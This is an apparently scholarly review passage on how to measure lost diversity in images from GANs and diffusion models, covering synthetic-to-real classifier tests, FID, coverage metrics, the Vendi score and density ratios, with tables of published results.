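The simplest experiment used the 75-dimensional Gaussian and needed no classifier. Santurkar and colleagues compared 2.5 million samples each from the real distribution and the GAN's. The real data had a variance of 1 in every direction, but the GAN's variances were uneven. Mode collapse could not explain this, because the real data formed a single group.

The mean was nearly right, with a squared error of 0.35. With the correct covariance, that error would have produced a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.18. The actual divergence was about 2,061, so almost all of it came from the wrong covariance. Yet the discriminator's final loss was 1.21, not far below the 1.39 it would get under the usual objective by assigning every sample a probability of one half of being real. The discriminator barely detected that the generated data was too narrow in some directions,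 so it gave the generator little training signal to widen them.

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) repeats the experiment and gets a more extreme result. An ordinary GAN learned the variance in one direction and practically ignored the other 74. The paper also proposes a change to the training updates that counters the two networks' tendency to cycle rather than converge. With this change, the GAN learned all 75 variances approximately, with values between 0.6 and 1.5. The narrowing therefore came from how the two networks trained against each other, and a different training rule could largely prevent it, at least on this simple problem.

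### Counting classes

Santurkar and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and LSUN, a set of photos of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. To measure mode collapse, they trained a GAN, without class labels, on real images with equal numbers from each class. An annotator then labeled the GAN's samples, and they counted how many fell into each class. A generator that had learned the data well would produce equal numbers from each class.

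They ran this test on three sets of faces with four classes each, such as every combination of makeup and smiling, and on sets of three and five kinds of room. All the GANs departed from the balanced mix. (One of them, BEGAN, did not converge on the rooms, so they left it out there.)

The makeup annotator was correct on 90.9% of real faces and the smiling annotator on 92.4%, so if their errors were independent, they put about 16% of faces in the wrong one of the four classes. Errors like these can hide mode collapse. If a GAN produced only smiling faces, an annotator that misclassified 7.6% of them would still label some as unsmiling. Errors that favour one class could also make a balanced set of faces look imbalanced.

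The count also misses any loss of diversity within a class. A GAN that kept producing the same four faces, one for each class, would show no loss by this measure.

### One generator for each class

The second protocol measures boundary distortion, and it includes what is now called the synthetic-to-real test:

1. Choose two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces.
2. Train a separate GAN on each class.
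3. Draw as many generated images as there were real ones, and label each with the class of the GAN that made it.
4. Train a classifier on the generated images, and another with the same design and settings on the real ones.
5. Compare the two classifiers on real images that neither has seen.

Santurkar and colleagues used two kinds of classifier, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) and a linear model (a learned weighted sum of the pixel values). They chose the linear model because even networks with only a few layers overfitted the generated images. They also trained both classifiers on random subsamples of the real images, to express the loss of accuracy as an equivalent loss of data. The table gives the results for smiling, where guessing would score 50%.

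| Training data | Linear model on its training data | Linear model on real test images | ResNet on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,160 real images | 85.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| About 2,400 real images | 87.6% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| About 600 real images | 91.5% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| About 300 real images | 93.7% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| About 150 real images | 95.0% | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| 156,160 from WGAN | 96.8% | 83.4% | 65.3% |
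| 156,160 from ALI | 94.5% | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| 156,160 from DCGAN | 100.0% | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| 156,160 from Improved GAN | 100.0% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| 156,160 from BEGAN | 98.5% | 69.5% | 64.1% |

Every GAN's images made a worse training set than the real ones. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that a GAN trained on about a hundred thousand images produces data only as useful for training a classifier as a couple of hundred real images. This roughly matches the result for DCGAN with the linear model. With that model, WGAN's images were as useful as roughly 1,000 real ones, and those from BEGAN and Improved GAN were as useful as fewer than 150. With the ResNet, each of the five GANs' image sets did worse than 150 real images.

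These equivalents measure how well a GAN's images train a classifier, not how many different pictures the GAN can make. A GAN could produce an unlimited number of different faces, all with the same broad smile, and still train a classifier no better than a handful of real photographs would. A random sample of 150 real faces comes from the true distribution, so a classifier trained on it makes errors due to chance, which more samples would reduce. The 156,160 generated faces are plentiful but come from the wrong distribution. The equivalent also depends on the classifier, since WGAN's was about 1,000 images with one classifier and under 150 with the other.

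### Ten times as many samples

Because more images are easy to generate, Santurkar and colleagues also trained the linear model on ten times as many. In the smiling test, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points for four of the GANs and rose from 80.1% to 82.4% for ALI. In a test on male and female faces, accuracy fell for Improved GAN, from 75.6% to 71.0%.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, independently developed a nearly identical test and saw a similar limit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped rising at 15,000 to 20,000 generated images for SNGAN, the best GAN they tested, and at about 5,000 for DCGAN.

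So a shortage of generated samples does not explain the linear model's errors. But the result cannot show whether the GANs left out some faces altogether or only made them too rare, because the linear model is misspecified, and wrong proportions in the training data bias a misspecified model however many samples it gets. Its lower accuracy on real data (85.6% against the ResNet's 92.4%) shows the misspecification. A ResNet might have learned from the extra examples of rare faces, but Santurkar and colleagues report the test with ten times as many samples only for the linear model.

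The larger samples show that the linear model overfitted by learning a rule that worked for generated faces but misclassified 23% of real ones, not by memorising individual images. A colour picture of this size contains 12,288 numbers, and a linear model with one weight for each cannot memorise arbitrary labels for 1.56 million pictures. Yet it classified that many DCGAN images with no recorded error, so it would almost certainly have done about as well on new images from the same two GANs.

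Santurkar and colleagues infer that the boundary between the classes is simpler in generated data, probably because the GANs miss the variety near it. This fits boundary distortion, since two classes that have lost their outer parts hardly overlap and so are easy to separate.

### Bedrooms and kitchens

The gap was much larger for scenes. A ResNet trained on 200,000 real images of bedrooms and kitchens was 99.1% accurate, while ResNets trained on generated images scored between 51.2% and 56.2%, little better than guessing.

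| Training data | Agreement of labels with the annotator | Linear model on real test images | ResNet on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 real images | 98.2% | 64.1% | 99.1% |
| About 200 real images | – | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| About 50 real images | – | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| ALI | 94.1% | 60.0% | 56.2% |
| DCGAN | 92.7% | 56.5% | 51.2% |
| WGAN | 87.8% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| Improved GAN | 84.2% | 55.9% | 51.2% |

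The linear model is a weak test of diversity here. It did as well with about 200 real photographs as with 200,000, so more variety would not have helped it beyond that point, even with a perfect generator. The ResNet can use the variety, but its failure has more than one possible cause.

The annotator disagreed with 6% to 16% of the labels on the generated images, compared with 2% on the real ones. Some generated bedrooms may have looked like kitchens or like no recognizable room, so the assumption that labels keep their meaning is weaker for these images than for the faces. But if the wrong labels were scattered at random, they alone would be unlikely to lower a ResNet's accuracy to 51%. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that poor image quality and low diversity both contributed.

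### Labels that agree too well

They reasoned that if an annotator recognises the generated images as members of their classes, the labels are sound and the images are good, so a lack of variety probably explains the poor classifiers. For smiling, the annotator agreed with 93.3% to 98.4% of the generated labels, compared with its 92.4% accuracy on real test images.

Santurkar and colleagues take this as confirming the covariate-shift assumption. But if an annotator does better on generated images than on real ones, the generated images include fewer hard cases. Real photographs include half-smiles and odd expressions that the annotator mislabels, and the GANs may rarely have generated these. That would support the claim that diversity was lost, but where the classes overlap, it would undermine the claim that the labels were unchanged.

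The results for black hair fit this reading well. The annotator was right on 84.5% of real images, and a linear model trained on real images scored 76.5%.

| GAN | Agreement of labels with the annotator | Linear model on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| ALI | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| DCGAN | 86.7% | 70.9% |
| Improved GAN | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| BEGAN | 87.6% | 67.6% |

High agreement with the annotator does not guarantee useful training data. The GAN whose labels agreed most with the annotator made the worst training data, and the one whose labels agreed least made the best, though with only five GANs this could be chance. Smiling showed no such pattern, and for bedrooms and kitchens the GAN with the highest agreement also gave the best linear model.

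High agreement with the generated labels is also not evidence that the real and generated distributions match. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) uses a standard inequality to bound the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. This distance is at least the difference between a classifier's error rates on the two, whichever rate is higher. For smiling, the annotator agreed with 98.2% of WGAN's labels, 5.8 percentage points more than for real data, so the distance between real and generated data (pictures and labels together) is at least that large. The linear model trained on the larger DCGAN sample gives a stronger bound of about 23 points. Neither bound is enough to tell whether the inputs or the label rule changed.

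More recent generators can produce the same pattern. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023) report that a classifier with 96.34% accuracy on real images reached 98.68% on StyleGAN-XL images, although they had first discarded those that another classifier was unsure about.

Santurkar and colleagues also computed a version of the Inception score, a common measure of generated images. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 2 when the annotator is certain about every image and the classes are equally common. A GAN could therefore get a perfect score by repeating one clear face for each class. For smiling, real images scored 1.69 and images from Improved GAN scored 1.88, although the linear model trained on the Improved GAN images was one of the two worst.

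### Two generators, two fingerprints

The annotator's check does not rule out another explanation. In the second protocol, every smiling face comes from one GAN and every unsmiling face from another. If each GAN leaves its own faint trace on its pictures, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on the training data by identifying the generator rather than the smile. It would then have little basis for classifying real photographs, which carry neither trace. An annotator trained on real images might not detect the traces.

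Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, show that even near-identical GANs leave different traces in their images. They trained ten copies of one GAN on the same faces, changing only the random seed, and then trained a classifier to tell which copy had made a picture or whether it was a real photograph. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time for faces and 97.0% for bedrooms. GANs trained on separate classes differ far more than these copies did.

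Recognising the generator would explain why the ResNets fitted their training images perfectly and then did so badly, and why they did worse than the linear model on the same faces. The linear model reached 83.4% when trained on WGAN's images, so missing information about smiles cannot be the only reason the ResNet reached just 65.3%.

The fingerprint explanation works less well for the linear model. Yu and colleagues found that simple methods were poor at telling the copies apart. Matching each face to the known picture with the most similar raw pixels gave the right answer 10.9% of the time, close to the 9% expected from guessing. The GANs of 2018 may have left cruder traces, but the linear model classified smiles correctly in 83.4% of real photographs, so it had learned more than a fingerprint.

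Shmelkov and colleagues made this shortcut harder by using one generator for all classes, with the desired class as an input, and they still found a gap. Classifiers trained on SNGAN images had 82.2% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.8% for classifiers trained on real images. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the figures were 45.0% and 69.4%. A single generator can still leave slightly different traces in each class, so this design weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

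They also damaged real CIFAR-10 images to see how the tests respond. Replacing between 1% and 20% of the pixels with noise barely affected classifiers trained on the damaged images, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images fell from 82% to 15% when it was tested on them. Keeping fewer images had the opposite effect, lowering the accuracy of classifiers trained on the reduced set but barely affecting the test that used the classifier trained on clean images. High agreement with an annotator is therefore good evidence that images don't have crude damage like this noise. But the noise was the same for every class, so the experiment does not cover traces that reveal the class.

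### Which classifier does the measuring

Santurkar and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the classifier, but they say that other measures of GANs also rely on a network and that the GANs' relative performance stayed the same when they tried other classifiers.

Their published results contradict this for the two classifiers they report in full. On the smiling task, ALI's images ranked second of the five with the linear model but last with the ResNet, while BEGAN's moved from last to second. On male and female faces, Improved GAN ranked last with the linear model (75.6%) and first with the ResNet (71.7%).

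The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a related index, the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images divided by that of one trained on real images. For WGAN's smiling faces, this ratio would be 97% with the linear model and 71% with the ResNet, so someone choosing training data could draw opposite conclusions depending on which classifier they used.

Shmelkov and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, ranked four GANs on CIFAR-100 in the same order as a convolutional network did. But the accuracies were very different. For SNGAN, the forest reached 15.2% and the network reached 45.0%.

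The result also depends on the task. A GAN that generated every kind of smile but only young faces might do well on a smiling task and badly on an age task. Santurkar and colleagues reply that the GAN is trained without information about the task, so good accuracy suggests that it has captured the whole boundary of the distribution. One task is weak evidence for that, and they suggest tasks with more classes as a stricter test.

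### Copies of the training set

A GAN that stored its training images and returned them at random would pass the synthetic-to-real test. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such memorization unlikely, citing earlier work on the GANs of the time. A memorizing GAN would do no harm if the only goal were an accurate classifier, since its output would be as good as the real training set. It would be unsuitable for anyone who needed to keep the original images private or wanted new ones.

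Partial copying is harder to rule out. Shmelkov and colleagues treat it as a sign of memorisation when a classifier trained on real images does much better on generated images than on unseen real ones, as the annotator for smiling did. A GAN that reproduced a few hundred training faces with small variations would get high agreement from the annotator but make a poor training set, and drawing ten times as many samples would not help. Several of the GANs showed this pattern. Copying would still be a loss of diversity, but the remedy would be to stop the generator from copying. A classifier's accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish such a generator from one that invents new faces within too narrow a range.

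## Measuring missing coverage directly

A classifier trained on generated pictures reveals lost diversity only where that loss affects its performance on its task. Other measures compare real and generated inputs directly, without labels or a task. For pictures, nearly all of these measures compare features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

### Scores that mix fidelity with diversity

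The Inception score needs only generated pictures. An ImageNet classifier gives each picture a probability for each of 1,000 classes, and the score is

exp(average of D(P(y | x) ‖ P(y)))

where P(y) is the average of those probabilities over the whole set. As with the two-class version that Santurkar and colleagues computed, a generator could get close to the maximum, here 1,000, by repeating one clear picture per class. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, measured only about 331 for real ImageNet photographs.

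The Fréchet distance, usually in the form of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), does use real pictures. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each set and compares the two. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals

(m_T − m_G)² + (s_T − s_G)²

Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is 0.25 for a generator that is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5, for one that is too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and for one with the right spread but a mean of 0.5. The distance therefore measures the size of the error but can't show whether the generator's output is too narrow, too wide or shifted.

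FID also depends on the number of pictures. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of ImageNet with the whole training set and found an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 real photographs and 0.85 for 50,000. Several generators in the same paper scored between 1 and 2 with 100,000 pictures each, which makes them appear better than the 10,000 real photographs.

### Counting neighbours

Precision and recall measure unrealistic samples and missing coverage separately. The usual method draws a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour, and treats the union of these balls as the real support. Precision is the share of generated points inside this support. Recall is the share of real points inside the union of balls built the same way around the generated points.

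Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two alternatives that use only the balls around real points. With N real and M generated points,

density = (1/kM) · Σ (number of real balls that contain generated point j)

coverage = (1/N) · (number of real balls that contain any generated point)

where the sum runs over all generated points. Suppose the real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k is 1. Every ball then has a radius of 1. If all five generated points are at 2.1, each lies in the balls around 2 and 3, so density is 2 and coverage is 0.4.

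| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 2.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Four at 2.1, one at −10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

High density with low coverage usually means that the generator concentrates on a small part of the real distribution. Density adds little here, though, because the evenly spread points in the last row score almost as high. The second row shows that a single outlier can inflate recall. The stray generated point at −10 is 12.1 away from its nearest generated neighbour, and a ball of that radius around it contains the real points 0, 1 and 2, which raises recall from 0 to 0.6.

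Even a perfect generator rarely reaches a coverage of 1. Naeem and colleagues prove that its expected density is 1 and its expected coverage is

1 − [(N − 1) ⋯ (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) ⋯ (M + N − k)]

Even when the real and generated distributions are identical, expected coverage is only 0.56 with five real points, five generated points and k = 1, so a coverage of 0.4 is weaker evidence of lost diversity than it looks. "Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models" recommends 10,000 points of each kind and k = 5, which raises the expected coverage to 0.969.

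By the same reasoning, if the real and generated samples are large and equal in size, and the density ratio w hardly changes within a ball, the chance that a real point's ball contains no generated point is about [w/(1 + w)]^k. With k = 5, the generator for the pet door would cover 99% of real frontal views of dogs, 85% of side views and 22% of rear views, and overall coverage would be 0.80. If the company drew twenty times as many generated pictures as real ones, coverage of rear views would rise to 97% and the score would no longer reveal the shortage.

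Recall responds less to such a shortage, because the balls around generated points grow where those points are sparse. Naeem and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They used a set of real images in place of generated ones and gradually replaced the images of other digits with images of zeros. Coverage fell steadily, while recall hardly changed until zeros made up more than 90% of the set.

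### Outliers, neighbourhood size and features

Stray samples inflate recall in practice too. When Naeem and colleagues added the most unusual images from StyleGAN, an image generator, to its more ordinary ones, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Outliers among the real data distort density. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports that the generator RESFLOW had a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10. Of 50,000 real images, 48,373 had no generated image in their ball, so coverage was about 3%. Four real images had more than 10,000 generated images each. These four were odd pictures, including a nearly all-grey ship and a horse with apparently two legs, and their balls were very large because no other real images were near them. Limiting every radius to the median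 reduced density to 0.00. RESFLOW's high density and low coverage matched the pattern of a concentrated generator, but its main fault was that its images lay far from nearly all real ones.

Vashist and colleagues object that the scores depend heavily on k. For one recent ImageNet generator, raising k from 1 to 3 to 5 raised recall from 0.44 to 0.70 to 0.80, and coverage from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.97. The objection is weak for coverage, because the formula predicts these values for a perfect generator. Surprisingly, coverage could not distinguish this generator from real photographs, at least with Inception network features.

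The choice of features can greatly change measured coverage. Naeem and colleagues tested a generator of spoken digits by converting the audio to images. Coverage was 0.020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet and 0.653 with features from a network with random weights. They preferred the second figure because the generated recordings, though poor, included many different digits. A company without independent knowledge of its data's diversity would not know which figure to trust.

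### The 2025 critique and the replies

Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data, where the right behaviour is known. A program applied preset pass marks to the results. In one check, the real data had ten clusters and the generator gradually dropped nine. In another, the generator produced one wide cluster in place of two real ones. Other checks added an outlier, rounded the data to whole numbers or changed one feature among many. Most checks had one criterion for whether the score behaved sensibly ("purpose") and another for whether it came close to 0 or 1 when it should ("bounds").

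Every measure failed many checks, and none passed the purpose criterion for rounded data, for a change in one feature among many, or for two partly overlapping cubes. The failure on a single changed feature matters most for the pet door, because the direction a dog faces may affect only a few of the features that describe its picture. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, two random points are typically about 44.7 apart, and moving one of them by five standard deviations in a single feature increases the typical distance only to 45.0.

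Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures may help to rank generators but cannot establish that one is good enough. They also found that the size of the real dataset still affected scores at around 10,000 points. They answer the objection that artificial checks are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. This is a fair warning, but not every failure matters to every user. For example, rounding to whole numbers is a problem for tables but not for photographs. Räisä and colleagues also left out measures that produce a curve, such as the one by Sajjadi and colleagues. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues that such curves capture differences between distributions that single numbers miss.

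Salvy and colleagues responded with new measures. Their clipped coverage counts the generated points in each real ball, divides by k and caps the result at 1. It then averages these values across the balls and converts the average into the number of samples a perfect generator would need for the same score. In the five-point example, a perfect generator would average 0.33 with two points and 0.43 with three, so a coverage of 0.4 corresponds to between two and three good points out of five. They tested clipped coverage with the same checks. The table shows the number of passes reported in the two papers, including those for probabilistic recall, which replaces the yes-or-no membership test with a probability.

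| Diversity measure | Purpose checks passed (of 14) | Bounds checks passed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour recall | 5 | 4 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 |
| Probabilistic recall | 7 | 2 |
| Clipped coverage | 7 | 6 |

Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures of their own measure, clipped coverage. Two were near misses, scoring 0.947 and 0.941 against a pass mark of 0.95. In another check, clipped coverage fell when the generator added invented clusters to the real ones. Salvy and colleagues consider this drop correct because, with a fixed number of samples, the invented clusters leave fewer samples for the real ones.

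Clipped coverage depends on fidelity as well as diversity. Moderate truncation narrows a generator's output, but in a test on a generator of bedroom images it raised clipped coverage, because more samples landed in the densest regions of the real data. Coverage fell only under stronger truncation, when whole parts of the distribution disappeared. A rise in clipped coverage therefore doesn't prove that a generator's output has become more varied.

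In ordinary coverage, one generated point can cover many real ones. *CADMA (2026)* instead pairs real points one-to-one with generated points inside their balls and counts the pairs. If one of the five generated points were at 2.1 and the other four were far away, ordinary coverage would still be 0.4, but only one pair would be possible, so the score would be 0.2. In four tests with known answers, the score's average error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for clipped coverage and 0.209 for ordinary coverage.

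Vashist and colleagues construct two different pentagons of points for which precision, recall and coverage are all 1 and the Fréchet distance is 0. Their replacement metric, Chamfer-Coverage, uses no balls and is the average distance from each real point to the nearest generated one. It is 0.1 for the evenly spread set and 1.22 when all five generated points are at 2.1.

Two of the results cited in favour of Chamfer-Coverage can be interpreted differently. When real photographs stood in for generated ones, Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 with 10,000 photographs to 9.56 with 50,000, while recall stayed near 0.5. But the source was equally diverse in both cases, so the improvement reflects only the number of samples. When increasing noise was added to copies of 5,000 pictures, coverage stayed at 0.99 or above, while Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 31.4 to 35.0. Coverage was the better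 measure of missing content in this test, because every original still had a recognizable counterpart.

Researchers have begun to use such measures beyond pictures. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text (2026)* applies them to datasets for training language models.

### Repeats and variety within the generated set

Another approach, the birthday-paradox test, is to look for repeats in the generated data alone. It is named for the fact that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. The tester draws batches of increasing size, uses a program to find the most similar pairs in each, and judges by eye whether any pair shows essentially the same picture. If a generator produces r different pictures equally often, the chance that a batch of s pictures contains no repeat is about exp(−s²/2r). So if half of all batches of size s contain a repeat, r is about 0.72s², which is about 115,000 pictures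 for batches of 400.

When some pictures are more common than others, the test estimates 1/Σ P_G(x)², which can be far smaller than the number of different pictures the generator can produce. If half of a generator's output is spread evenly over 1,000 pictures and the other half over a billion, the estimate is about 4,000. The test can therefore detect heavy repetition, but a generator that never drew a dog from behind could still pass by making billions of different frontal pictures. The result also depends on what the tester counts as the same picture.

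The Vendi score measures variety more gradually. It starts from a table K of similarities between all pairs of n samples, in which identical samples have a similarity of 1. The eigenvalues λ of K/n then add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(Σ λ · log(1/λ))

The score ranges from 1, when all n samples are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Suppose two pictures of dogs have a similarity of 1 when they show the same view and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues are then the shares of the three views, and the score is 2.80 for real dogs at the pet door and 1.58 for generated ones.

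The score needs to be compared with that of real dogs, because it contains no information about them. A generator that drew 85% of its dogs from behind and 1% from the front would also score 1.58. One that produced dogs, butterflies and random noise in equal parts would score 3, more than the real dogs. The choice of similarity function matters as much for this score as the choice of features does for coverage. If the function treats images that differ in any pixel as completely dissimilar, any set without exact copies gets the maximum score.

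### Estimated density ratios

The density ratio gives a value for each input, so it can show where coverage is missing. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use the same relative ratio as Liu and colleagues, with an equal mixture of real and generated data:

r(x) = 2w(x) / [1 + w(x)]

The measure is 2 for real inputs that the generator never produces, 1 where the real and generated distributions agree, and 0 for generated inputs that could not be real. For the dogs, it is 0.74 for frontal views, 1.36 for side views and 1.90 for rear views.

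To estimate it, they train a network g to maximize

1 − ½E_T[g(x)^(−½)] − ½E_mix[g(x)^(½)]

where E_mix is the average over the equal mixture. The best g is r itself. The maximum is the squared Hellinger distance between the real distribution and the mixture, an overall score between 0 and about 0.293. For the dogs it would be only 0.017, so the overall score conceals the shortage that the value of 1.90 makes obvious.

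Xu and colleagues tested the benefit of the bounded range on two Gaussians whose means were 8 apart. A network that estimated the ordinary ratio extrapolated badly and gave a distance that was far too small. When the same kind of network estimated the relative ratio instead, it gave almost exactly the right limit. They also used the method on handwritten digits and found that a GAN produced too few 1s and 6s.

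The results for faces are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues compared real celebrity photographs with 160,000 faces from a diffusion model, using raw pixels because they found that extracted features smoothed out the differences. The estimated ratio was lower for 159,719 of the generated faces than for any real face. They still conclude that coverage was good, because the ratios of real and generated faces spanned a similar range. At most 281 generated faces support that conclusion. They had also trained the ratio network on the real faces they evaluated, so it may have partly memorized them.

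They then tested which of 40 attributes were associated with high ratios among the real faces. The strongest association was with "5 o'clock shadow", which they take to mean shadows from strong lighting. The phrase normally means beard stubble, so the generator may instead have made too few unshaven men. Either reading is more useful than a single score because someone can check it by looking at the pictures.

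### What a discriminator can tell

A perfect discriminator's output is r(x)/2, so it contains the same information as the relative ratio. With equal numbers of real and generated pictures, its accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance. Suppose a fifth of real dog pictures show the dog from behind, and a generator never draws that view but is otherwise perfect. The best discriminator is then right only 60% of the time. If every generated picture had a faint texture that real pictures lack, accuracy would rise to 100%, even if no view were missing.

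High accuracy alone, such as the near-perfect separation of real and generated bears and big cats, therefore cannot identify diversity loss. The ratios for individual pictures are more useful for this if they differ between kinds of picture. If rear views have ratios near 2 and frontal views have ratios near or below 1, missing rear views are a likely explanation. But if every real picture has a ratio near 2, a trace common to all the generated pictures would also explain the result.

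## Image classifiers trained on generated data, 2019 to 2026

The GANs of 2018 made small pictures of faces and rooms. A year later BigGAN-deep, a GAN that takes the desired class as an input, could generate almost photorealistic pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ravuri and Vinyals tested whether these pictures were also good training data. They replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated picture of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the result and measured its accuracy on real photographs, which they call the classification accuracy score. This is the synthetic-to-real test with a fixed dataset, size and classifier, so researchers can use it to compare generators released years apart.

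### Better image scores, worse training data

The table gives results for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the five the classifier rates most likely.

| Training pictures | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.09% | 91.47% | 331.8 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 65.92% | 109.4 | 11.8 |
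| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 43.4 | 38.1 |

Training on BigGAN-deep images lowered top-1 accuracy by 30 percentage points, or 41.6% of the accuracy with real images. (The paper's abstract swaps the 41.6% with the 27.9% fall in top-5 accuracy.) Accuracy was much higher with VQ-VAE-2, although both standard scores rank it far below BigGAN-deep. HAM, another generator that is not a GAN, beat BigGAN-deep by a similar margin at 128 by 128 pixels. VQ-VAE-2 and HAM both train by maximizing likelihood or a bound on it, which penalizes a generator for neglecting real inputs. The diversity account predicts their advantage over BigGAN-deep, but their different designs could also explain it.

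Ravuri and Vinyals ran a cleaner test within one generator, varying the truncation of BigGAN-deep's random input while keeping its weights fixed. With the tightest truncation, the Inception score was 339, slightly above that of real photographs, but a classifier trained on the images was only 5.1% accurate. Loosening the truncation raised accuracy to 42.65% while the Inception score fell to 109. The added variety therefore raised accuracy eightfold, even though the individual pictures got worse. Loosening it further lowered accuracy slightly, to 41.0%, so the remaining 30-point gap to a classifier trained on real photographs must come from something that truncation cannot restore.

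Classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognized none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, but did slightly better than classifiers trained on real photographs for six classes, including red foxes and strawberries. Classifiers trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognized at least some real examples of every class. The zero accuracy on balloons shows that BigGAN-deep failed on that class, but not whether its balloons lacked variety or were unrealistic.

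Later generators lost less variety. Wu and Farnia measured diversity within ImageNet classes for 20,000 pictures from each source. Real photographs scored 54.2, and BigGAN's pictures scored 17.0. Among the diffusion models, ADM scored 22.5, LDM 47.9 and DiT-XL-2 50.0.

### A generator fine-tuned on ImageNet

In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) narrowed the gap between classifiers trained on generated pictures and those trained on real ones. They fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on the ImageNet photographs. They also searched for the sampling settings that produced the best classifiers, and chose a guidance scale of 1.25 for the part of the model that generates the initial small picture. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million of the generated pictures had a top-1 accuracy of 69.24%, compared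 with 73.09% for real data. The gap was wider for stronger classifiers, between 6.2 and 8.4 points in the eleven other set-ups they tried.

Greater diversity probably explains only part of the improvement. Before fine-tuning, Imagen's pictures made a very poor training set when the prompts were short class names. Azizi and colleagues suggest this was because some names fit several kinds of object, Imagen's representation of a class differed from ImageNet's, and Imagen's usual strong guidance reduced variety. Fine-tuning and weaker guidance could have helped with all three problems.

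Image quality also affected accuracy. A classifier trained on pictures generated at 256 by 256 pixels reached 64.96% accuracy. Enlarging the pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 with Imagen's final stage raised this to 69.24%, even though they were shrunk again before training. That stage adds detail but can hardly add new poses or backgrounds, so the 4.3-point gain probably has little to do with diversity. The gain is larger than the 3.9-point gap that remained between training on generated pictures and training on real ones.

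### Newer generators, less accurate classifiers

Fine-tuning requires the real training set, which many users don't have. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested text-to-image models as released. They generated 100,000 pictures with each model, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using a guidance scale of 2, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set. The table gives the results when the prompt was just the class name.

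| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
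| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

(Adamkiewicz and colleagues mention thirteen models in most of the paper and fourteen in the conclusion. Their results cover these thirteen.)

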